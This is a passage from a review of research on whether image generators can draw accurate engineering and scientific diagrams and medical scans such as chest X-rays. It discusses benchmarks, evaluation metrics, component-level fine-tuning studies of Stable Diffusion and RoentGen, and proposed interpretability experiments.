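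| FLUX.2 dev | 1.4 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2 | 30.4 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 55.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol writing code | 62.5 | 42.3 | 31.6 | 28.2 | 53.3 | 37.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra writing code | 65.4 | 45.5 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 58.4 | 40.5 |

The scores are low partly because Hu and colleagues kept only prompts that five image generators did poorly on. Systems outside that group, including all those in the table, have an advantage over the five. The scores also leave out pictures on which the judge couldn't mark the evidence. This happened more often with weaker generators, so their scores may be too high.

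Results are better on ordinary exam questions. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets 1,000 drawing tasks in ten subjects. In engineering, which includes schematics and section views, Nano Banana Pro got 71.2% of the pictures entirely right, GPT-Image-1.5 got 44.1%, and no open model exceeded 4.5%. With partial credit, Nano Banana Pro scored 95.1 out of 100 and the best open model 48.9, so many failed pictures contain much of what the task requires. The judge, GPT-5, had a reference picture but no measuring aids, so it may have missed small geometric errors.

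### Labels and unstated conventions

Scientific figures have conventions of their own, such as a blunt-ended arrow for inhibition and a double layer for a cell membrane. Chen (2026), in *Can AI Draw Science?*, introduces SciDraw-Bench, a set of 32 tasks with lists of the labels, relations, components and conventions that each figure needs. A pilot covered eight tasks and three systems, with two pictures per task. Two vision-language models scored everything except the labels:

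| Measure | SciDraw AI | Qwen-Image | Ideogram v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Content and relations | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Structure | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Conventions | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Overall | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Text was the weakest area only for SciDraw AI, though Chen calls it the bottleneck for every system. The two general-purpose generators scored lowest on conventions. SciDraw AI is a scientific illustration platform that adds its own instructions to each prompt, and these may spell out the conventions the other two systems miss. It may also use a better image model. Running one image model with and without the instructions would separate the two effects. The pilot has only 16 pictures per system, and the comparison with human ratings is unfinished, so its results are tentative.

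*Knowledge Visualization* (Zhao, Jin et al., 2026) tests unstated knowledge more directly. Its benchmark, KVBench, covers 150 concepts in each of six high-school subjects, in English and Chinese. Every concept has a brief caption from a textbook and a detailed one that describes what the diagram should show. Most of the 14 generators did better with the detailed caption, so they could draw some things that they left out when given only the brief one. A few weaker models, including Janus-Pro and OmniGen2, did worse, apparently because they couldn't follow such long instructions.

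The same researchers propose a correction method, KE-Check. It first expands the brief prompt with subject knowledge and drawing conventions. A multimodal language model then writes a checklist, checks the generated picture against each item, and combines the violations into one set of instructions for an image editor. They tested each part on Qwen-Image:

| Version | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
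| Brief prompt | 20.1% | 25.7% |
| Expanded prompt | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| Expanded prompt and correction without a checklist | 46.5% | 30.7% |
| Full KE-Check | 47.7% | 30.2% |

The gains came from expanding the prompt and from inspecting and correcting the picture, and they were much larger in Chinese. The checklist the method is named after made almost no difference. The automatic judge's ratings matched those of experts on only about 80% of items, so differences of a point or less mean little.

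### Drawings as sequences of coordinates

In *DrawingsDreamer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to write a drawing as a sequence of numbers and markers instead of pixels. For a straight line, the model writes the coordinates of the end point and then a marker showing that they belong to a line. Curves work the same way with more coordinates. Further markers close each path and each view. The front, right and top views share one scale, which keeps their sizes consistent.

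The training data are drawings made from 160,414 3D models. The language model trained at first mainly on restoring a missing path, then on completing missing views, and finally on translating between the three flat views and an isometric view, which shows the object at an angle. Throughout training, it also generated whole drawings from scratch.

In one test, each system had to produce the front, right and top views from the isometric view. GPT-4o received five worked examples. OmniSVG generates vector graphics, and Zero123 generates new views of an object as ordinary images. The researchers compared the lines with the correct ones by the Chamfer distance,

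$$\mathrm{CD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{q\in Q}\lVert p-q\rVert+\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\min_{p\in P}\lVert q-p\rVert ,$$

where $P$ is the set of line pixels in the generated view and $Q$ the set in the correct one. The formula adds the average distance from each generated pixel to the nearest correct one and the average distance in the other direction. A distance of 1 is the width of the picture.

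| System | Drawing commands correct | Coordinates correct | Structural similarity | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 35.5% | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Zero123 | – | – | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| OmniSVG | – | – | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| DrawingsDreamer | 89.8% | 80.8% | 0.94 | 0.02 |

OmniSVG scores close to DrawingsDreamer on structural similarity, although its lines are far from where they should be. Mostly white images score as similar on this measure even when their lines differ, so it is a poor test of a drawing.

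Liu and colleagues attribute much of the gap, particularly with OmniSVG, to vision encoders trained on natural images, which they consider bad at capturing exact alignment. That can't explain GPT-4o's result, because it received the drawings as text. A simpler explanation is that DrawingsDreamer was trained on a huge number of drawings from the same collection, while GPT-4o was given five. The command score also requires each command to appear at the expected place in the sequence, so a correct drawing loses points if its lines are in a different order. To test the encoder explanation, researchers would have to train two versions of a model on the same drawings, one with images as input and one with coordinates. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they can do.

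DrawingsDreamer sometimes leaves out a hole or adds a slot, and it gets dimensions wrong on thin or elongated parts. It also rounds coordinates to 256 steps. Even if the 300-unit panel filled the whole width, one step would be nearly 1.2 units, and the closest the model could get to a hole centre at 60 would be about 59.8. Its vocabulary has no markers for dashed lines, labels or dimensions, so it can produce well-aligned outlines but not complete engineering drawings.

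### Writing code instead of pixels

A language model can also write a program that draws the picture. A command for a circle with centre (60, 50) and diameter 16 draws exactly that circle, so errors come from choosing the wrong numbers or commands rather than from imprecise drawing. *PaperBanana* (2026) found that an image generator produced more attractive statistical plots than code did, but with more wrong numbers and repeated elements.

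In *GenOlympiad*, GPT-6 Astra met every hard requirement on 40.5% of prompts by writing code, compared with 23.9% for the best image generator. The comparison favours code somewhat, because the prompts were chosen to be hard for image generators and the coding models had web search.

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in the table twice, once writing code and once rewriting prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, which allows a closer comparison. The two approaches did about equally well on text and unstated calculations. Code was ahead by 12 points on symbols, 7 on quantity and precision, and 16 on space and 3D. This suggests that the image generator loses some of a good plan's precision when drawing it. The categories average only 89 prompts, so the smaller gaps could be chance. Code also failed more than 70% of the prompts about space and 3D, so the image generator's imprecision can't be the only problem there.

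A model that can write exact coordinates may still produce an unusable design. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6 Astra build 3D models from text and from engineering drawings. From text, it met all the listed requirements in all 12 cases, and 11 of the results were valid solids. From drawings, all the parts were valid in six of eight cases. Three of the eight involved parts that had to fit together, and only one of those three assembled properly. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026), a set of 100 CAD tasks, includes five editing tasks on which all 13 systems tested scored zero.

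### Missing conventions or imprecise lines

Some failures are clearly about precision. The panel prompt states every size and position, so missing knowledge about panels can't explain a slot drawn 3 units off. *MathGen* (2026) found the same kind of weakness in mathematical diagrams. GPT-Image-1 passed 68% of the plane geometry tasks but only 16% of the function tasks, which require the exact shape of a curve. *GRADE* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, found that Nano Banana Pro sometimes correctly identified in its written reasoning what had to stay fixed, but then changed it in the picture.

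Models can also make mistakes when the lines are in the right place. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra rebuild printed construction drawings as CAD files. It scored 95.5 out of 100 for geometry but only 59.9 when each line also had to be on the right layer. The task named the nine layers, and the print preserved line weights and types, so the model had to work out what each line was for. GLM-5.3-Flash had less accurate geometry but scored 70.8 with layers included. Drawing lines precisely and knowing what they mean therefore seem to be at least partly separate abilities.

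A third kind of error is miscalculation. In another of their tests, a new dimension required other values in the drawing to change, and GPT-6 Astra got only 47.9% of those values right. In one example, it gave a reinforcing bar's length as 7,902 millimetres instead of 8,712, which also made the totals wrong. A perfect circle command or a memorised convention wouldn't have prevented this error.

Rewriting a prompt can help tell these causes apart. In *GenOlympiad*, rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT-Image-2.5's score on unstated calculations from 6.5 to 55.8, so the generator could often draw the answer once the prompt included it. On space and 3D, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, though the difference may be due to chance. For those prompts, either the rewriter didn't work out the geometry or the generator couldn't draw it. The rewritten prompts in KnowVis left the same ambiguity.

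### Looking for a convention inside a generator

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have located or edited a drawing convention inside an image generator. Suitable tools exist, such as the DreamReader toolkit by Prakash and colleagues, which combines methods for localisation, steering and sparse autoencoders in one interface. But such a study would need different prompts and measurements from those researchers have used for faces and styles.

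A study of where a model stores a drawing convention would first need an open model that follows the convention reliably. Open models score so low on engineering tasks that researchers would have to start with something simple, such as a block with one hole. If the prompt "an engineering drawing of a block with a hole" usually produces dashed lines for the hidden edges, the model supplies a convention that the prompt doesn't state, much as it supplies a president's face.

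The paired-prompt test suggested above for facts would work here too. Researchers could use "a simple sketch of a block with a hole" as the second prompt and look for the layer whose copied activations bring back the dashed lines. CLIP-Score would be useless, since both pictures show a block with a hole. A program would have to find the hidden edges and check whether they are dashed, much as Staniszewski and colleagues used text-recognition software for written words.

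The layer that restores dashed lines might only carry the instruction to draw in a technical style. Experiments should therefore test several conventions separately, such as dashed lines and the arrangement of views. An edit that switches a model from first-angle to third-angle projection should also work for new parts and prompt wordings, and should leave the shape of each view unchanged.

Testing precision requires different methods, because the position of a hole comes from the prompt and not from a stored fact. Researchers could pass a correct drawing through the model's image encoder and decoder without any denoising, and measure how far the lines move. If the lines stay in place, compression isn't the main cause of the errors. Researchers could then train a simple readout to predict the hole's position from each layer's activations. If early layers contain the correct position and later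 ones don't, the model loses it while drawing. If the readout doesn't find the position in any layer, the model may never have converted the prompt's numbers into a location in the image, or the readout may be too simple to detect it.

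## Medical scans

A generated medical scan, like a generated engineering drawing, can look right and be wrong, but its errors are harder to see. Almost anyone can check whether a drawing of a plate has a hole in the middle, but it takes a radiologist to judge whether a chest X-ray shows a small pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall.

A generated scan may have anatomical errors, such as misshapen shoulder joints or a misplaced organ. The anatomy can also be correct but the disease on the wrong side of the body. In other cases, the disease named in the prompt may be missing, and the scan looks like a convincing image of a healthy chest.

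By convention, radiologists view a chest X-ray as if facing the patient, so the patient's right side appears on the left of the image. If the prompt asks for a right-sided pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the generator has to put the fluid on the left of the image, although this convention isn't in the prompt. Because the prompt names the effusion, knowing how one looks is visual knowledge.

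### Scans from general-purpose generators

In *IMAGINE-E*, Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted six image generators to produce a frontal X-ray of a healthy chest and a cross-sectional CT scan of a brain. DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 did best on the X-ray, with only minor errors in the shoulder joints. Midjourney's picture resembled an X-ray but had serious errors in the heart and liver, and Ideogram 2.0 drew the lungs in the wrong shape. Only FLUX.1 produced something close to a real brain CT. Lei and colleagues suspect that its training data included good medical images.

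Lei and colleagues also scored the pictures out of ten. FLUX.1 got the highest human score, 7.78, but the lowest CLIP-Score. Stable Diffusion 3 came second with a human score of 6.66, although the researchers describe its X-ray as inaccurate and its CT as unrealistic. The human scores are a rough guide, because the researchers gave them without radiologists and a third of the marks were for attractiveness and safety. Neither prompt asked for a disease or named a side of the body, so the test covered only anatomy.

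Radiologists judged more recent images in a study that the journal *Radiology* published in March 2026. The journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, announced the results in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). The 17 radiologists came from 12 centres in six countries, according to AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?*. They first saw X-rays of several body parts, some real and some generated by GPT-4o, and then a set of chest X-rays, half real and half from RoentGen, a specialist generator.

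Particle.news' *Deepfake X-Rays Can Fool Radiologists and AI, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the radiologists could tell real images from generated ones about 75% of the time on average once they knew that some were fake. For the set with RoentGen's images, RSNA reports accuracy of 62% to 78%.

These figures measure realism. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports a more useful figure for clinical content, diagnostic accuracy, which was about 92% for both real and generated images. So GPT-4o's X-rays usually showed a finding that radiologists could identify. GPT-4o's actual success rate may be lower, because the researchers may have discarded failed images before the test. GPT-4o is also an older model, and newer generators may do better.

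### Testing the parts of Stable Diffusion

Specialist generators offer evidence about where knowledge is stored that general models don't. Their developers start with a model that contains little knowledge of a subject and can see which parts they have to change before it draws the subject correctly.

*Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2022) tested the three main parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately. The researchers first passed real chest X-rays through the image encoder and decoder with no denoising in between, the same test suggested above for engineering drawings. A radiologist gave 100 of the results an average rating of 4.51 out of 5, and no image had lost diagnostic information in a potentially dangerous way. Small printed letters became illegible, and some wires and rib edges blurred.

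An existing X-ray classifier gave a similar result. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks an image with a disease above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For pleural effusion, the AUC was 0.877 on the originals and 0.881 on the reconstructions. It fell from 0.766 to 0.728 for lung lesions and from 0.811 to 0.791 for pneumothorax. The autoencoder can therefore preserve most findings without medical training, though it may lose some of the smaller ones.

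For the text encoder, they used a readout test on 700 summaries from radiology reports. They turned each summary into a vector, found the ten most similar summaries, and counted how many had the same diagnosis:

$$\mathrm{CheXpert@10}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|\{j\in N_{10}(i):y_j=y_i\}\right|}{10}.$$

Here $N_{10}(i)$ is the set of ten summaries closest to summary $i$, and $y_i$ is the diagnosis for summary $i$. Averaged over the diagnoses, CLIP scored 52.9%, better than four of the six medical text encoders tested. The best of the six, a version of CXR-BERT, scored 61.1%. But counting shared words scored 41.5%, so much of the result needs no medical knowledge. The test also shows only that CLIP groups similar reports together, which an encoder can do without any information about what the diseases look like.

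They then tried to make the model draw pleural effusions, using ten hand-picked X-rays, five with an effusion and five without. The table shows how well the classifier could distinguish 50 pictures that should contain an effusion from 50 that should not.

| Part changed | AUC | Requested effusions detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 10% |
| Text encoder replaced, whole-prompt vectors translated | 0.14 | 0% |
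| Text encoder replaced, token vectors translated | 0.58 | 44% |
| Vector of one new token trained | 0.74 | 24% |
| U-Net trained | 0.46 | 0% |
| U-Net trained, with prior preservation | 0.98 | 90% |

The two replacement tests swapped CLIP for CXR-BERT and used a small network to convert CXR-BERT's vectors into CLIP's format for the unchanged U-Net. The resulting images often didn't look like X-rays at all. An encoder with more medical knowledge helps little if the image network can't use its output.

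Training a single new token left the model's existing weights unchanged, yet the classifier found effusions in 12 of the 50 images. The original network could apparently draw something like an effusion given a suitable vector, although the trained vector may also have encoded some of what an effusion looks like.

Training the U-Net worked best, but only with prior preservation, a technique from DreamBooth that keeps training the model on examples of what it could already draw. Without prior preservation, the classifier found no effusions in the generated images. Even so, the Fréchet Inception Distance for the effusion prompt was nominally better without it, at 0.041 compared with 0.086 (lower is better).

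### RoentGen and the role of the text encoder

Ten training images can't show what each part would learn from a large collection. Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022), in *RoentGen*, therefore trained Stable Diffusion on 38,009 frontal chest X-rays and the summaries of their radiology reports, all from one Boston hospital. They left the autoencoder unchanged and varied the other two parts:

| U-Net | Text encoder | Distance from real X-rays | Findings detected (AUC) | Report match |
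|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original CLIP | 47.7 | 0.50 | – |
| further trained | CLIP, trained | 3.6 | 0.81 | 18.9 |
| further trained | CLIP, frozen | 9.2 | 0.80 | 13.5 |
| trained from scratch | CLIP, trained | 4.9 | 0.82 | – |
| trained from scratch | CLIP, frozen | 16.5 | 0.77 | – |
| trained from scratch | SapBERT, frozen | 6.0 | 0.81 | 19.0 |
| trained from scratch | RadBERT, frozen | 6.7 | 0.75 | 16.3 |

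The distance is a Fréchet distance computed with features from a chest X-ray classifier. The AUC is an average over five common findings, and the same average for real X-rays is 0.82. For the report match, a second model wrote a report from each generated image, and software compared the report's clinical content with the prompt. Real X-rays scored 22.5.

The U-Net's earlier training on ordinary pictures mattered little. A U-Net that started from random weights performed nearly as well as one that started from Stable Diffusion's weights, as long as the text encoder was trained with it. Most of what RoentGen needs to draw an X-ray can therefore come from the X-rays it is trained on.

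Freezing CLIP, the text encoder, made the images less like real X-rays and lowered the report match from 18.9 to 13.5, but hardly changed the AUC. This is probably because the U-Net can learn what common findings look like by itself, using whatever vector CLIP gives for "effusion", while a trained or medical encoder helps with the rest of the report, such as a finding's size and position. SapBERT, which already contained medical knowledge, did as well as a trained CLIP on the report match without any training on these X-rays.

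However, when Chambon and colleagues repeated the readout test after training, CLIP's average score over all diagnoses had fallen. With a high learning rate, it fell from 40.5% to 34.4%, although the score for pneumothorax rose from 48.6% to 59.8%, the improvement highlighted in the paper's abstract. With the lower learning rate that produced the best images, the average fell to 30.2% and the pneumothorax score stayed about the same.

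The pictures became much better while the encoder became worse at grouping reports by diagnosis. The U-Net may have learned to use distinctions in the text vectors that this readout doesn't measure, or it may now do more of what the encoder did before. Either way, a readout from the encoder is a poor guide to what the whole generator can draw. The same training also made the model forget ordinary subjects, and this happened faster when the encoder and U-Net were trained together.

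These experiments show where Stable Diffusion can learn about disease, which isn't necessarily where a trained model stores that knowledge. They treat the whole U-Net as one part, so they are much coarser than the experiments in which Zarei and colleagues trained a few located blocks.

Two radiologists rated how well 107 of RoentGen's pictures matched their prompts, from −2 for no match to 2 for a perfect one. Their average ratings were 0.41 and 0.29, where 0 means the picture shows the main finding but not everything in the prompt. They also compared 104 generated X-rays with real ones side by side and could usually tell which was real, mainly because RoentGen drew electrodes and other devices badly. The radiologists in the 2026 study found RoentGen's images harder to spot, probably in part because they didn't see a matching real X-ray beside each one.

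### ChexGen

*A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChexGen, which replaces the U-Net with a diffusion transformer that takes in the prompt through cross-attention. Its developers collected about 960,000 chest X-rays from eight public datasets. Many came with only labels, such as a diagnosis and the patient's age, so the developers used a language model to turn the labels into short descriptions. They trained ChexGen first on this large but less reliable collection at low resolution, then on X-rays with real radiology reports at 512 by 512 pixels.

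Two radiologists, both co-authors of the paper, rated pictures for 150 cases without knowing which model had made them. The scale again ran from −2 to 2:

| Radiologist's experience | ChexGen | RoentGen |
|---|---|---|
| First, 10 years | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| Second, 20 years | 0.49 | −0.14 |

Both radiologists preferred ChexGen by similar margins. But their scores for each model differed by about 0.9 points, more than the difference between the models, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. By the second radiologist's standard, the average ChexGen image still left out a good part of what the prompt described.

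Ji and colleagues attribute the weaknesses of earlier models to limited training data and older network designs. ChexGen differs from them in both, and in its training schedule, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of its diffusion transformer. Training a U-Net on the same 960,000 images would show how much the transformer contributed.

ChexGen can also take an outline or a box that marks where a disease should appear, so the model has to supply only the disease's appearance. Ji and colleagues used such images to train a network to outline pneumothoraces in real X-rays. Adding two generated images for each real one raised the overlap between the network's outlines and the correct ones from 0.34 to 0.42, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that enough of the generated pneumothoraces were in the right place to help with training.

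### Checking for the disease in the prompt

In *CSEval*, Cronshaw, Vilouras and colleagues (2026) measured how often a generator draws the disease named in the prompt. They took a publicly available diffusion model trained on X-rays from the same hospital as RoentGen's, wrote 31 prompts such as "large left apical pneumothorax", and generated ten pictures for each. A radiologist scored each picture 0 if it didn't match the prompt, 1 if the disease was right but its severity or location was wrong, and 2 if it was a strong match.

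Their automatic measure translates the picture back into text. One model writes a report on the generated X-ray, and another extracts the findings, body parts and relations between them from both the report and the prompt. The score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of items in the report that also appear in the prompt, and $R$ is the share of items in the prompt that also appear in the report. They compared it with the Fréchet distance and with BioViL-T, a counterpart of CLIP for X-rays.

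| Finding | Radiologist (0 to 2) | CSEval | BioViL-T | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 1.70 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 7.42 |
| Pleural effusion | 1.62 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 6.57 |
| Opacification | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 4.80 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 8.08 |

The generator almost never drew a pneumothorax. Its 120 pictures averaged 0.14, so at least 103 of them scored zero. The radiologist knew which disease each picture was supposed to show, which if anything would have made them more likely to accept a doubtful one.

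The Fréchet distance did not reveal this. The enlarged hearts scored nearly as badly as the pneumothoraces, and opacification (cloudy areas in the lung) scored best. The metric does not take the prompts into account, so a set of realistic healthy chests can score well.

CSEval was the only automatic measure that ranked the four diseases in the same order as the radiologist, though BioViL-T swapped only one neighbouring pair. For individual images, the rank correlation with the radiologist was 0.375 for CSEval and 0.291 for BioViL-T. Neither correlation is high enough for the measure to replace a radiologist. CSEval gave effusions only 0.16, although the radiologist rated them nearly as good as the enlarged hearts, so its scores aren't comparable between diseases. The generator, the report writer and the extraction model were all trained partly on X-rays from the same hospital, so they may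 share errors.

Pneumothorax may be hard to generate partly because it often shows only as a fine line along the edge of the partly collapsed lung. The small drop in the autoencoder test suggests that compression can blur such details. Pneumothorax is also rare in RoentGen's training data, appearing in 1,413 of 38,009 images, compared with 7,859 for pleural effusion. Rarity can't fully explain the difficulty, because opacity was more common than either condition and still scored lower than effusion in CSEval.

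RoentGen's own results for pneumothorax look much better. The classifier's AUC was 0.76 on RoentGen's images and 0.78 on real ones. RoentGen may be a better generator, but a classifier can also respond to things that accompany a disease, such as the tube doctors insert to drain the air. A radiologist who checks for the air would not be misled by such things.

### Changing an existing scan

General-purpose models can also alter a scan that the user supplies. *MedGEN-Bench* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 6,422 items built from X-rays, CT, MRI and other medical images. The image tasks include removing an artefact, marking a structure and reconstructing an organ. A medical vision-language model scores each result from 1 to 5, with or without a reference image for comparison.

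On the editing tasks, the judge's order for the top three systems was the reverse of the order by similarity to the reference image:

| System | Judge, with reference | Structural similarity | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL with GPT-image-1 | 4.02 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 3.85 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.77 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Either kind of measure could be misleading. A system can satisfy the judge by following the instruction, even if it redraws the whole scan and changes the patient's anatomy. A similarity measure would penalise those changes, but it would also penalise a harmless change in contrast, and its score might barely drop if a lesion were missing.

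Yang and colleagues had three clinicians rate 1,000 cases to check the judge. The judge's overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the clinicians' scores and differed from them by just under one point on average. Agreement was weaker on whether the clinical findings were right (an average difference of 1.19 points) and on whether the model had invented or left out something important (1.21 points). The judge is therefore least reliable on the questions that matter most for a scan, and the quarter-point spread among the top three systems is weak evidence of a real difference.

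The best system, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, scored only 2.90 on tasks that could call for both an image and text. These scores can't show whether a model lacks the medical knowledge or fails to use it.

### Locating disease knowledge

The component experiments suggest that the U-Net is the part that most needs to learn how disease looks, and that the text encoder helps with detailed prompts. Results from other adapted models are harder to interpret. *Prompt to Polyp* (Chaichuk, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) used colonoscopy and radiology images to compare fine-tuned versions of FLUX and Kandinsky with a small model that has a clinical text encoder. The large models produced more faithful images, while the small one achieved comparable quality with less computation. The models differ in size, design and earlier training as well as in their encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect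 of medical knowledge in the encoder.

*RoentMod* uses the knowledge in RoentGen's weights to add a disease to a real X-ray while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. It is meant to test whether programs that read X-rays respond to the wrong disease, for example by reporting pneumonia when only the heart has changed. Because it edits X-rays without changing the weights, it doesn't show where RoentGen stores its knowledge of the disease.

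RoentGen has the same architecture as the Stable Diffusion model that Basu and colleagues traced, so the methods described earlier, including prompt swaps and sparse autoencoders, should work on it. A prompt swap could give a few cross-attention layers "left-sided pleural effusion" while the others receive "right-sided pleural effusion". If the fluid changed sides and the rest of the chest stayed the same, information about the side would enter the image through those layers. Swapping "effusion" for "no effusion" would separately test where information about the disease enters. Disease and side might enter at different layers, which would help explain images that show the correct disease in the wrong place.

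Work on language models suggests that any such map may apply to only one model. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) examined how activations cluster in five models, which weights most affect the answer, what removing a layer does, and whether copying a layer's activations from one prompt to another changes the answer. In Llama 3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, most medical processing appeared to happen in the first half. Knowledge about drugs, for instance, seemed to be in layers 15 to 45. In GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-32B, most of the analyses pointed to the second half instead.

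The four methods didn't always agree within one model either. For diseases in Llama, they pointed to layers 0 to 5 or possibly 27 to 37. The prompts also tested associations between words, such as migraine and headache. A language model can link "pneumothorax" to "collapsed lung" without containing any information that would help an image network draw the thin line at the lung's edge.
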